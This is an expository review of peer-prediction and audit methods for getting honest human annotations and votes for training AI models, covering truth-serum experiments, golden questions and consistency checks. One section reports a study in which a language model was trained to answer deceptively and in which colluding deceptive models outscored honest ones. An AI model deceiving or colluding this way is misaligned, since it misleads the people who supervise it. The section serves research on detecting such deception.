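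Groups that communicate can do more damage, and under the Bayesian truth serum they can also coordinate their predictions. In the refusal example, suppose the 30% who favour refusal all predict that only 1% will choose it. The typical prediction falls from about 20% to 7%, and their answer scores 1.42 instead of 0.40. If the method gives predictions the same weight as answers, the bad predictions lower each of their scores by about 0.78, but they still score higher overall. A single contributor in a large group could not gain this way, because one prediction barely moves the average.

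### How people with unusual values score

All these methods assume that people give different answers because they happened to receive different evidence about a common situation. That assumption fails when people answer differently because their values differ.

Suppose an annotator likes blunt responses, but most of the pool likes gentle ones. The annotator prefers blunt response A to gentle response B, and expects most colleagues to judge a middling response C worse than B and better than A. If C has a 30% chance of beating B and a 70% chance of beating A, an honest report earns −0.8 under the bonus-penalty rule and a false one earns 0.8. Chen and colleagues give a similar example with phones, where an early adopter may gain by misreporting if the rule compares them with two people who want something cheap and reliable. They consider their assumption reasonable for judging the quality of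 a language model's outputs but warn that it may fail for political opinions. The rule still worked in further tests on the sushi data with a less uniform group, so it can work when preferences vary somewhat.

Scoring over many items has the same weakness. An annotator who matches colleagues on 40% of shared items and 50% of unrelated ones scores −0.1 by answering honestly, but could score 0.1 by reversing every answer.

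The Bayesian truth serum is less biased against minorities, and Prelec designed it to remove any bias towards the consensus. How well it protects a minority still depends on what its members believe about everyone else. Suppose members of a small religious community know that they make up 2% of contributors and that outsiders put the figure at about 10%. An answer that only the community gives would score log 0.2, or −1.61, while the majority's answer would score about 0.09. Members would score higher by hiding their view, because outsiders overestimate how many people share it.

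The proofs concern average scores, so even an honest person with ordinary views can score badly. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) ask how well the scores people receive reflect the quality of their reports. Their setting is a course in which students mark each other's work and earn part of their own grade for marking well. They point out that a student who deserves a B should not get an A with 80% probability and an F with 20%.

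They ran several mechanisms on simulated students and on real marks from four semesters of a course. Most of the mechanisms measured quality poorly compared with simple baselines, and those that measured it best were highly vulnerable to strategic marking. Adding a statistical model of how students mark improved some mechanisms on both counts. The rewards were grades, so the finding is directly relevant to schemes without money. If a developer used peer-prediction scores to decide who gets more work, some careful annotators would probably lose out by chance. A student with about ten assignments a term provides too little data for luck to average out.

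### What a score can buy

Rawat lists the truth serum and agreement scoring among the ways to get honest feedback for RLHF, but describes both as payment schemes. The mathematics doesn't require cash. Shnayder and colleagues say that points, status or course grades would work, as long as each extra point is worth the same to the person who earns it. Faltings and colleagues also allow any form of recognition that people value.

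Because every point must be worth the same, points can't be used to reward rank, for example by inviting only the ten highest scorers to the next round. Rewards for rank also distort proper scoring rules. Using points as entries in a draw for the same invitation would come closer to what the theory needs, because each point would add roughly the same chance of winning.

Influence over the outcome is a much more problematic reward, because peer prediction assumes that people care about their answers only for the score they earn. Shnayder and colleagues exclude cases such as a diner who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more customers. A contributor to a constitution is in much the same position, since they would have little reason to want influence unless they cared about the result.

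A contributor's report also affects other people's scores, unlike under the quadratic score, which compares each report with a later result. Someone who wants their opponents to lose influence can therefore answer in a way that makes those opponents look wrong. Chen and colleagues' model explicitly excludes this motive and the wish to distort the final ranking.

The majority can gain influence even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose 60% of contributors belong to one camp and 40% to another, and the two disagree on every item. Each round, the organiser compares each contributor with another drawn at random, gives the contributor a point if they agree, and raises the contributor's weight by 10% per point. The larger camp's weights grow by an average of 6% a round and the smaller camp's by 4%. After 50 rounds, the larger camp has about 80% of the influence. Subtracting agreement on unrelated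 items wouldn't help, because if each answer is equally common overall, members of the larger camp would average 0.1 points a round and members of the smaller one −0.1.

Rewards unrelated to the outcome, such as public thanks or a certificate, avoid this spiral. They suit annotators better than contributors, who may care much less about a certificate than about getting a sentence into the constitution.

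### AI models as respondents

Developers don't need to find a reward when the respondents are AI models, because they can train a model directly on the score. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer to the same question. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters and saw no correct answers. The theory assumes that all the models share a prior belief, or that the pool is large and diverse enough for differences to average out. Collusion is still a problem. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once at least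 half the models were deceptive. The method also worked better in science and mathematics than in other subjects, and better on questions that require reasoning than on those that require knowledge. Across topics within mathematics, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80, but it was −0.56 in general knowledge and 0.02 in the humanities. The humanities result suggests the method may work poorly on questions about values, where there is no accuracy to measure.

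## Peer prediction tested on people

Under peer prediction, people can expect to score best by answering honestly if others do too. Only experiments can show whether people expect honesty from one another, or whether they respond to the scores at all. Nearly all the experiments so far have paid cash. They also differ in how well researchers can detect lies. Researchers know how often each answer should come up when participants report coin flips, but can only infer honesty from how the answers change when participants report opinions or past misconduct.

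### Agreeing on a false answer

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) had about 2,000 US workers on Mechanical Turk play a game about Halloween. A house gives out M&M's and gummy bears in one of two mixtures, and each player secretly receives one sweet. A clown then asks all the players what they got and pays each one according to how their claim compares with the others'. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of earlier claims. Each player earned $1 plus their average reward per round, which could be from $0.10 to $1.50.

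The researchers tried four payment rules, all of which made honesty an equilibrium:

| Payment rule | Average reward if all are honest | Reward if all make the same claim | Games that settled on a fixed pattern of claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46%, all on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| Three players, both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, all on gummy bears | Under 4% |
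| Four players, full agreement is unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% | None |
| Four players, full agreement pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

Under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to 46%. The four-player rules prevented this kind of agreement, but only 16% to 20% of players in those games were honest throughout. Under the rule that made full agreement unstable, more than half of players followed a strategy close to guessing.

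Another 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round. Two-thirds reported every sweet honestly, although they had nothing to gain by it. Gao and colleagues concluded that peer prediction may do harm when reporting honestly is as easy as reporting strategically.

The design favoured flat pay, however. Players only had to repeat the name of a sweet, so honesty took no effort. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 methods, makes this point and adds that playing many rounds of a very simple game made it easy for players to learn to beat it. The instructions never suggested that players ought to be honest. They presented either claim as acceptable and emphasised that the clown couldn't check, because Mechanical Turk workers tend to expect punishment for misreporting. The flat-pay players were also alone, with nobody to coordinate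 with, so the groups differed in more than the payment rule.

The experiment also used an early form of peer prediction that compares reports about a single item, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a rule that subtracts agreement on unrelated items. But the four-player results suggest that making lazy agreement unprofitable may not be enough, because players also have to recognise honesty as the better strategy.

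### Paying for effort

Comparing two long chatbot responses takes much more work than naming a sweet. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) tested whether a simpler scheme makes people work harder. Answering yes is a bet that the share of yes answers will be higher than a published estimate, and answering no is a bet that it will be lower. If the estimate is 60% and 82% of people answer yes, each person who answered yes earns 22 pence and each person who answered no loses 22 pence. As under the truth serum, people who treat their own view as a sign of what others think expect to earn more by answering honestly.

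In the first study, 210 students in the United States saw ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls. For each pair, they said which box a virtual coin flip had selected. They could see one ball from the selected box before answering, but only if they correctly counted the zeros in a grid of digits. One group received a flat £3.25. A second group gained 20 pence for each right answer and lost 20 pence for each wrong one. A third gained or lost money on bets about what the others would answer.

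Compared with flat pay, betting made students about 15 percentage points more likely to do the counting, and rewards for correct answers made them 23 points more likely. The researchers explained the betting rule in full but did not hint that honesty was the best strategy, so this is good evidence that the incentive itself changed behaviour.

But it changed effort, not honesty. Students who had seen a ball usually picked the box it indicated, even for flat pay. Most of Gao and colleagues' flat-pay players behaved the same way. An annotator who has already formed a judgment may not need a reward to report it, but may need one to read both responses to the end.

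Lehmann describes a forecasting trial by Karger and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. It recruited 1,284 people through Prolific, an online research platform. Those whose pay depended on predicting a skilled panel's forecasts were more accurate than those who were simply asked for their own, and about as accurate as those scored against real outcomes. But the people predicting the panel may have treated its forecasts as a stand-in for the truth, and annotators have less reason to see their colleagues' answers that way.

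### Invented names, coin flips and dice

To test the Bayesian truth serum, Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms on a list they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to know them was lying, careless or mistaken. In a laboratory experiment with 133 people, the truth-serum group's $25 prizes went to the third of its members with the highest scores, while the comparison group's went to a random third. In an online experiment with 117 students, members of the truth-serum group were paid according to their score on each item, while the comparison group received a flat 25 cents per item. Some participants also earned 10 cents in the laboratory, or 25 cents online, for every item they claimed to recognise.

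| Incentives | Invented items "recognised" in the laboratory | Invented items "recognised" online |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for honesty or exaggeration | 20% | 24% |
| Reward for exaggeration only | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum only | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and reward for exaggeration | 14% | 16% |

The serum removed almost all the effect of paying people to exaggerate. People in the laboratory also spent nearly a minute longer on the survey under the serum, so greater care probably explains some of the improvement. But the stakes favoured honesty, because claiming to recognise everything would have earned a participant about $4 more at the risk of losing a one-in-three chance of $25.

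Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, used much larger samples from Mechanical Turk. They asked 3,854 US workers to flip a coin five times in private and paid one cent for each head reported. About half the workers also read that an algorithm from MIT would measure how truthful they were and the top third would receive 50 cents.

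Workers reported tails 43% of the time without this message and 47% with it. Honest reporting should produce 50%. Assuming nobody falsely reported tails, workers misreported 14% of their tails as heads without the message and 6% with it. In another experiment, about 3,000 workers rolled dice and earned a cent for every point they reported. The message again made their reports more honest, but not fully so.

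### Whether the score or the message did the work

Researchers told most participants in truth-serum experiments that honesty would be rewarded but didn't give them the scoring formula, so those participants couldn't have worked out how to improve their scores. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and observes that participants behave the same whether or not anyone calculates the scores. According to Lehmann, the method reliably makes answers more accurate, and studies of it far outnumber tests of the serum itself.

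The coin experiment almost certainly tested the message. The result of one person's coin flip doesn't help predict how many others will report heads, so workers expected the same scores whichever way their coin landed, and the formula gave them no reason to be honest.

The dice experiment tried to separate the two explanations. One group only read the message, while another also saw the current score for every possible answer. The second group gave slightly more honest-looking answers, but the difference was not significant. Frank and colleagues accept that the threat of a truth-detecting algorithm may explain the message's effect, and suggest that "the threat of an angry god" might work too. They also raised pay in comparison groups to match the expected bonus, and found that extra money alone did not make people more honest.

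The best evidence for the scores comes from an experiment in which Weaver and Prelec left out the message. They showed 27 people the payments after each item, without explaining the payments or asking for honesty. Participants claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, and in the last quarter they claimed significantly fewer than the flat-pay group in the earlier online experiment.

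This experiment was tiny, and it used fixed scores from an earlier group that had heard that honesty pays. Participants were learning a stable set of payments and could not affect one another's scores, so the lazy agreement that Gao and colleagues observed couldn't have developed.

A developer could cheaply copy the message that honesty earns the most, but it's true only if the theory's assumptions hold and everyone else is honest too. Lehmann considers the promise potentially deceptive and warns that people may stop trusting researchers if they find out that it isn't always true. Annotators who work for the same company for months have more opportunity to find out than people who take one survey.

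### Votes, admissions and opinions

Researchers can't plant invented items among people's values, so Weaver and Prelec compared hypothetical votes with votes that counted. They asked 114 people whether to donate $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. If most voted against it, everyone in the binding group would receive the $4 instead. In that group, 44% voted to donate, compared with 76% when the vote was hypothetical. Telling people that the truth serum would reward honest answers to the hypothetical question lowered the 76% to 47%.

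A similar experiment by Barrage and Lee, which Lehmann describes, found a weaker effect. On average, 40% of students voted to donate when the vote was binding and 81% when it was hypothetical. Promising to reward honesty lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%, and warning students that people tend to overstate their generosity worked just as well.

Both experiments measured honesty against a binding vote, so a developer who can make votes binding has little need for the truth serum. It would be more useful in a purely exploratory survey, where people can make a generous or respectable choice without consequences for themselves.

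*Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) reports an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about their own misconduct. Some of them read that the truth serum rewards honest answers and received a link to Prelec's paper. They admitted to slightly more misconduct than the comparison group, and the difference was larger for practices they thought less defensible. The rewards went to charity because paying people individually would have conflicted with anonymity.

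More admissions probably mean more honesty here, since few researchers would invent misconduct. But it is doubtful that the scoring rule was responsible. Lehmann points out that the survey also asked how many guilty colleagues would deny their misconduct. Its designers evidently expected some dishonesty, which the serum's guarantee rules out.

#### Two registered reports

In a registered report, reviewers approve the hypotheses and analysis before the researchers collect their data, so the researchers can't later choose whichever test looks best. Neither of the two registered reports on the truth serum found the predicted benefit.

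Schoenegger had previously found that the Bayesian Truth Serum changed people's answers to four of seven philosophical questions. *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (Schoenegger and Verheyen, 2022) repeated the test with 706 people in the UK, who rated their agreement with statements on a seven-point scale. The topics included torture, free choice and moral responsibility, so this is one of the closest tests to a vote on principles. Everyone received £1.15. People in the truth-serum group also read that honest answers would score well, and the top-scoring third of that group received another £1.

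The answers in this group did not differ significantly from those in the flat-pay group on any question. In one comparison, the p-value exceeded the preset threshold of 0.007 by less than 0.00001, and small effects could have gone undetected. If people were already answering honestly for flat pay, the serum could not have made their answers more honest.

The report also tested parts of the serum separately. Similar bonuses for unspecified "quality" made no significant difference compared with flat pay. Asking people to predict others' answers as well as give their own significantly changed the answers to one question, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. This may be a drawback for developers, because the serum needs these predictions and making them may alter the opinions being measured.

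Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people from six English-speaking countries whether they agreed with socially undesirable statements. The survey had two parts, taken a couple of days apart, and paid £1 in total. In two of the three groups, participants read that an algorithm would score their truthfulness and that the top half would win a 50 pence bonus for each part. The researchers paid one of these groups the first bonus before the second part started, hoping to convince people that the scheme was real.

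Neville and Williams expected the promise of a reward for honesty to increase agreement with the undesirable statements. Instead, the truth-serum groups agreed with them less than the flat-pay group did, and the early payment didn't significantly help. The finding counts against the serum if more agreement means more honesty, as the researchers assumed. But careless people may agree with undesirable statements by accident, so the truth-serum groups may have agreed less because they answered more carefully. The study has no independent measure of what people thought, so it can't rule this out.

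#### Betting on other people's admissions

Baillon and colleagues' second study used their betting scheme with UK students during the Covid-19 pandemic. Over two weeks, 642 students completed the main surveys, which asked whether they had been in situations that broke safety guidance, such as sharing a lift or standing too close to someone in a queue. The flat-pay groups received £1.75. The betting group received £0.75 plus £1 to bet with, and saw how many people had answered "true" the week before.

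On questions about whether something had happened at least once, betting raised the share of "true" answers by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 or 9 in the second. Another flat-pay group saw the previous week's figures, but its answers did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw no figures. So the increase seems to have come from the betting rather than from seeing the figures alone.

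Some of the extra admissions may have been false because, as with the Peer Truth Serum, outdated figures can make a false answer profitable. The researchers recognised part of this problem and dropped questions about whether something had happened three or more times. Almost nobody had answered "true" to those, so a few more admissions would have made "true" a winning bet. Betting did not seem to make much difference when the question was whether something had happened at least twice.

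In a vote on principles, using an old poll could likewise reward people for siding with a fast-growing campaign they disagree with. Lehmann also reports that betting lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the survey, and that a very similar scheme had no effect on truthful reporting in a separate study.

### Simply asking, and asking for a promise

Lehmann argues that researchers should judge these methods against simply asking people, since most surveys do that when they can't check the answers. By this standard, the evidence doesn't yet justify using peer prediction in science, policy or business, and Lehmann concludes that simply asking "mostly does just fine".

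One study in the review, by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, compared a flat fee with truth-serum payments for questions about health, well-being and language knowledge, and found no difference in the answers. When the researchers preselected an answer, more people kept it, and truth-serum payments slightly reduced this tendency. The payments therefore seem to reduce carelessness more than lying.

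Asking people to be honest works less well when they have a reason to lie. In Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people who were asked to answer honestly still claimed to recognise 42% or 55% of the invented items when each claim earned them money. Contributors who want to change a model's behaviour have a comparable reason to misreport, though many may feel worse about misstating a moral conviction than about falsely claiming to know a brand of rum.

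A promise to tell the truth might strengthen the request. Jacquemet and colleagues (2009), whose work Weaver and Prelec summarise, asked people to sign a solemn oath before bidding in experiments. The researchers had told some participants what an item was worth to them, and those who took the oath bid closer to that value. When people bid to protect dolphins, the oath reduced the exaggerated offers that are common when no real money is at stake. Nobody in these experiments had a financial reason to deceive.

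Weaver and Prelec then tested the oath against the truth serum with 70 people, all of whom were paid 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. Signing was voluntary, and the researchers excluded two people who refused. Those who signed claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% under the serum. The experiment had no group that received neither treatment, so it doesn't show whether the oath had any effect. But 52% is close to the rate in the earlier online experiment among people who were rewarded for exaggerating and hadn't signed an oath.

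A pledge costs almost nothing and requires no false claim about scores, so a developer could reasonably try one with annotators who have no stake in the answers. The evidence suggests a pledge is less likely to restrain a contributor who badly wants a particular result.

### What carries over to rewards other than money

The flat-pay results are the easiest to apply, because nobody in those groups earned more by being honest. They suggest that many people will report what they know when it takes little effort and they have no reason to lie. The tests that found more honesty or effort under peer prediction mostly offered a cash bonus, and a badge or a good rating may matter less to an annotator.

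John and colleagues' survey is the main exception, since the reward was a donation. It suggests that people may respond to a promise to reward truthfulness even when somebody else receives the money. But it doesn't show how much the donation contributed, because the group offered the donation also read that the scoring method rewards honesty. Comparing that message with and without a donation would help separate the two effects.

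Lehmann's review includes two examples from outside paid surveys. One is a computer game that von Ahn and Dabbish created in 2004, which showed two players the same picture and rewarded them for giving it the same label. The game produced useful labels, but it had the usual weakness of output agreement. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write just "lynx" if the other player probably won't know the species.

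In the other example, Radanovic and colleagues used a version of the Peer Truth Serum for peer grading in a real class and found a small but significant improvement. This trial is more relevant to a standing group of annotators than a ten-minute survey is, but students grading one another's work can apply shared standards that people judging political questions may not have.

The coordination in Gao and colleagues' game could easily happen without cash. If annotators want points or a good rating and can see how others have answered, they have the same reason to settle on whichever answer scores best. None of these experiments rewarded participants with influence over later decisions, so it is unknown whether contributors would answer more honestly to earn that influence.

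## Audits: hidden test questions, repeated questions and spot checks

A developer can also test people's work directly, by hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary ones, asking the same question twice, or checking claims against records. These audits can reveal a good deal about how a person answered, but each has a blind spot:

| What to check | How to check it | What a good result doesn't rule out |
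|---|---|---|
| Attention | Hidden questions with known answers | Careful lying on the other questions |
| Consistency | The same question asked twice | The same lie told twice |
| Identity | Documents or account records | A real person who misreports |
| Authorship | Writing style, completion times, records of AI use | A false answer that the person wrote unaided |
| Supporting facts | Documents, measurements, outside experts | Disagreement about what the facts justify |

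No audit can check the value judgment itself. The developer can use call records to check a contributor's claim that a helpline gets 40 calls a week, but has no records to check the contributor's judgment that users' privacy matters more than getting them to call.

### Golden questions

Surveys often include an obvious attention check, such as an instruction to pick the first option. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* argues that hidden tests for preference data need two properties. The answer must be nearly certain, because if people split evenly on a question, a careful answer can't be told apart from a random one. The question must also resemble the rest of the batch, or annotators may answer only that question carefully.

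The paper uses a reward model to find suitable questions in the developer's own data. If the model gives the first response a probability $p$ of being preferred, the pair's certainty is

$$2\,\left|\,p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A pair at 99% scores 0.98, and a pair at 55% scores 0.10. The developer keeps the highest-scoring pairs and can ask experts to remove any that look doubtful. The researchers tested an open reward model on six sets of preference data. In most sets, the model agreed with the recorded label more than 90% of the time on the 10% of pairs it was most certain about, although the labels in one set came from GPT-4 instead of people.

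The paper recommends a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred, because annotators can more easily beat a test with only a few. Even a large set can't include contested questions, since those have no near-certain answer. An annotator who lies only about abortion and judges everything else carefully would therefore get full marks. The reward model also reflects the people who labelled its training data, so it may be confidently wrong about what a careful person from another culture would choose.

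#### Why longer tests help less than expected

A longer test measures accuracy more precisely, which lets a strategic annotator aim closer to the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. With 100 golden questions, an annotator who gets 90% right will pass almost every time, but could relax to 86% and still pass about 96% of the time. With 400 questions, an annotator who gets 86% right will pass almost every time, and could relax to 83% and still pass about 95% of the time.

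To keep the annotator at 90%, the company has to move the pass mark closer to 90%, and more careful people then fail through bad luck. Let $z$ be how far the annotator's accuracy lies above the pass mark, in standard errors, and let $\varphi$ be the height of the bell curve. With $n$ golden questions, a little extra effort raises the chance of passing in proportion to $\sqrt{n}\,\varphi(z)$. The annotator stops trying harder once that gain is no longer worth the effort. For effort to stay the same as the test gets longer, $\varphi(z)$ must shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, which makes $z$ grow only like $\sqrt{\log n}$. The chance of failing is roughly $\varphi(z)/z$, so it shrinks in proportion to

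$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}$$

The paper proves this rate for the variance of the pass-or-fail result. When failures are rare, this variance is almost the same as the chance of failing. The paper also proves that no pass mark can guarantee a faster rate.

If annotators never adjusted their effort, errors would fall exponentially as the test gets longer. A test that wrongly failed one in 100 careful annotators with 100 questions would wrongly fail about one in 10,000 with 200. When annotators do adjust their effort, going from 100 to 200 questions reduces the failure rate by only about a third.

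A reward that rises steadily with the score avoids some of this loss. Liu and colleagues compare what a company can achieve by monitoring a sample of work with what it could achieve by observing quality directly. With a proportional bonus, the gap shrinks like $1/n$, faster than with a single pass mark. But according to the golden-questions paper, a proportional bonus gives the company less exact control over how careful annotators are.

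#### The Prolific experiment

The researchers also tested golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of responses, two of them golden, and chose the safer response in each pair. Half the participants saw golden pairs that looked like all the others, while the other half saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Everyone received a base payment, plus a bonus worth half as much if they got both golden questions right.

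| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, if the person passed | If the person failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed did better on the rest of the work, so golden questions can help separate careful annotators from careless ones. The evidence that the disguised questions did this better is weaker, because a four-point difference could easily be due to chance in groups of 45. The researchers also chose the instructed answers at random, so they sometimes contradicted the task. One instruction was to select a response about how to humiliate an ex on social media, when the task was to choose the safer response.

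The experiment doesn't show that audits make anyone more careful, because all 90 participants knew about the test and the bonus from the start and there was no unaudited group to compare them with. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the results provide little evidence about how carefully people answer difficult questions.

#### Excluding people instead of withholding a bonus

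A developer who pays a flat wage could stop inviting annotators who fail audits. The strength of this incentive would depend on how much the annotator values future work. For someone who lives on this income, it could be much stronger than a small bonus, but it would have no effect on someone about to quit. Neither the theory nor the experiment covered this.

Exclusion also does more harm to a careful annotator who has bad luck. Under the paper's scheme, that person loses one bonus and can earn the next one. If a single failure ends the job and they have a 3% chance of failing each weekly test, their chance of lasting a year is about 20%. A developer could reduce the harm by requiring several failures before exclusion or allowing appeals.

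Exclusion can improve the data by removing careless people, even if nobody changes their behaviour. The Prolific results support this, since those who failed did worse on the other pairs. Excluding contributors is harder to justify, because removing inattentive members from a representative panel changes whom the panel represents.

### Asking the same question twice

When a question has no right answer, the developer can compare a person's answer with the one they gave earlier. Liu and colleagues set this method against the usual practice of having an expert check a sample of the work. If an annotator takes care over a share $\eta$ of the items and guesses the rest, the chance that two answers to the same question match is

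$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\delta$ allows for careful people who change their minds. The chance of matching an expert is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\,\bar{c}$$

where $\bar{c}$ measures how strongly annotators and experts lean the same way. It is 1 if they always agree and near 0 if most pairs are close calls. Suppose a careful annotator and an expert each have a 70% chance of choosing the more popular response. Then $\bar{c}$ is 0.16, and if $\delta$ is 0.1 the results are:

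| Share of items judged carefully | Matches with the person's own earlier answer | Matches with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 58% |
| 80% | 86% | 56.4% |
| None | 50% | 50% |

The first two annotators differ by nine points on repeated questions but by less than two on expert checks. To tell them apart reliably, the developer would need dozens of times as many expert checks as repeated questions.

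Liu and colleagues also calculated how many expert checks four real datasets would require. In three of them, most pairs were close calls, and reliably judging one annotator took 100 to 500 checks, even if the expert knew exactly what share of people preferred each response. An annotator may judge 1,000 pairs a week, so a company that could afford this many checks every week might as well have the experts do the annotation. Repeated questions needed fewer items than expert checks over a wide range of conditions. However, these comparisons rely on estimated preferences and assumed values of $\delta$, and no annotators answered questions twice or were rewarded for consistency.

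Repeating questions detects random answering, but it misses some lazy habits that produce consistent answers. An annotator who always picks the longer response will pass, and so will one who always picks the first response, unless the developer swaps the order. An annotator who lies to influence the model can also pass by repeating the same lie.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation job. They also suggest rewording some questions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various requests are, one annotator rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a differently worded version 0. Across three pairs of requests with the same meaning,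 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

### Whether consistency filters remove noise or people

A developer could drop the answers of inconsistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators from the PluriHarms data flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. The details of the analysis make these figures less dramatic.

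This analysis measured consistency without repeating questions. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation they would expect if they grouped that person's ratings at random. Someone who gives 5 to a question about the history of explosives and 95 to a request for bomb instructions will tend to look less consistent than someone who gives both 95, although the first person may be drawing a sensible distinction.

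The 13-point figure is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The appendix reports the flipped verdicts as counts from a simulation that drew five annotators at a time. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdicts on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. One would expect flips in both cases if the halves held different views, so they don't show that one half was supplying noise.

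The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as more harmful, so filtering by consistency would train a stricter model. The filter would remove a disproportionate number of permissive people, but probably not an easily identified social group, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained very little of the inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for the causes of inconsistency in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as answers without any real opinion behind them, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as signs of confusion or careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled view. This suggests that carelessness is a small part of the problem, but the classification isn't independent evidence of what the annotators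 were thinking. The researchers based it partly on the subject of the exchange, reasoning that a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about.

The statistical analysis of PluriHarms is a better guide to what a developer should remove. Differences between themes explain about half of the variation in consistency that annotators' traits don't explain, while differences between people explain only about 11% of it. Rewriting or dropping the questions that produce unstable answers therefore looks more promising than excluding the people who gave them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether either kind of filter produces a better reward model.

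The choice also depends on why the developer is asking. If annotators are providing evidence of a community's standards, an unstable answer is weak evidence and should count for less. If they have authority to help decide what the model does, they keep that authority even when their views are unsettled. A "don't know" option would let them stay part of the decision without inventing an answer.

### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

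Ordinary users choose their own prompts, so a developer can't easily give them golden or repeated questions. *Users as Annotators* proposes showing each user two responses from models of different quality. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's response with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ will choose it with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

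When $\mu$ is 74%, a fully attentive user should choose the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user who clicks at random in about 25. The developer can estimate a user's attentiveness from their total without reading the prompts or responses.

The researchers tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. A reward model chose the better response when a user was paying attention, and a coin toss decided when the user wasn't. The researchers then fine-tuned a language model on the choices of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. In the four main tests, the resulting model beat the original 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 58% to 67% for a model fine-tuned on everyone's choices. The improvement ranged from one to six percentage points.

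The gap in quality between the two models has to be moderate. If they are equally good, attentive and careless users look the same, and filtering had no effect on the win rate in the simulations. If one is much worse, careless users are easy to spot, but comparisons with very poor responses may teach the new model less.

Simulated users can't have unusual tastes that the researchers didn't give them. A real user may prefer the weaker model because its answers are shorter or less cautious, and the method would count that preference as carelessness. The paper suggests rewarding attentive users with points or badges instead of money, but this would encourage users to guess which response came from the stronger model, even if they preferred the other.

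### Checking claims without paying for honesty

Some contributors support their votes with factual claims. Suppose contributors to a public process are voting on a principle that a model should suggest a crisis helpline whenever a user mentions self-harm. The director of a helpline supports the principle and says how many more people the helpline would reach. The organiser could check the figure against call records, but this takes time.

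*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) works out how an organiser should handle people's claims when payments are impossible. The organiser has to accept or reject one proposal and can learn, at a cost, whether any person's claim is true. Anyone caught lying gets the outcome they didn't want.

Suppose a plain yes vote from the director gives the proposal a 50% chance of passing, and a strong claim raises this to 80%. If the organiser checks a share $a$ of the strong claims that would succeed, a liar wins with probability $0.8(1-a)$. Lying gains nothing if this is at most 0.5, so the organiser must check at least 37.5% of those claims. That is 30% of all strong claims, which equals the 30 percentage points that a strong claim adds to the chance of passing.

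The organiser doesn't need to choose these claims at random. Erlanson and Kleiner's rule is to check a claim only if it is decisive, meaning that its maker gets the result they want but wouldn't have with a plain vote. In the example, this happens 30% of the time, so the rule requires no more checks than the minimum. The checks always catch a lie that would change the result, and any other lie makes no difference. Honesty is therefore best whatever evidence the other participants have, as long as they report it honestly.

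The best mechanism is a vote in which people can offer evidence to gain extra weight. A plain vote has a fixed weight $\omega$, while a specific claim counts for the benefit it shows, $t$, minus the cost of checking it, $c$. With two participants, and an organiser who wants the greatest total benefit, the weight of a supporter's plain vote solves

$$\mathbb{E}[t] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\omega,\; t-c)\big]$$

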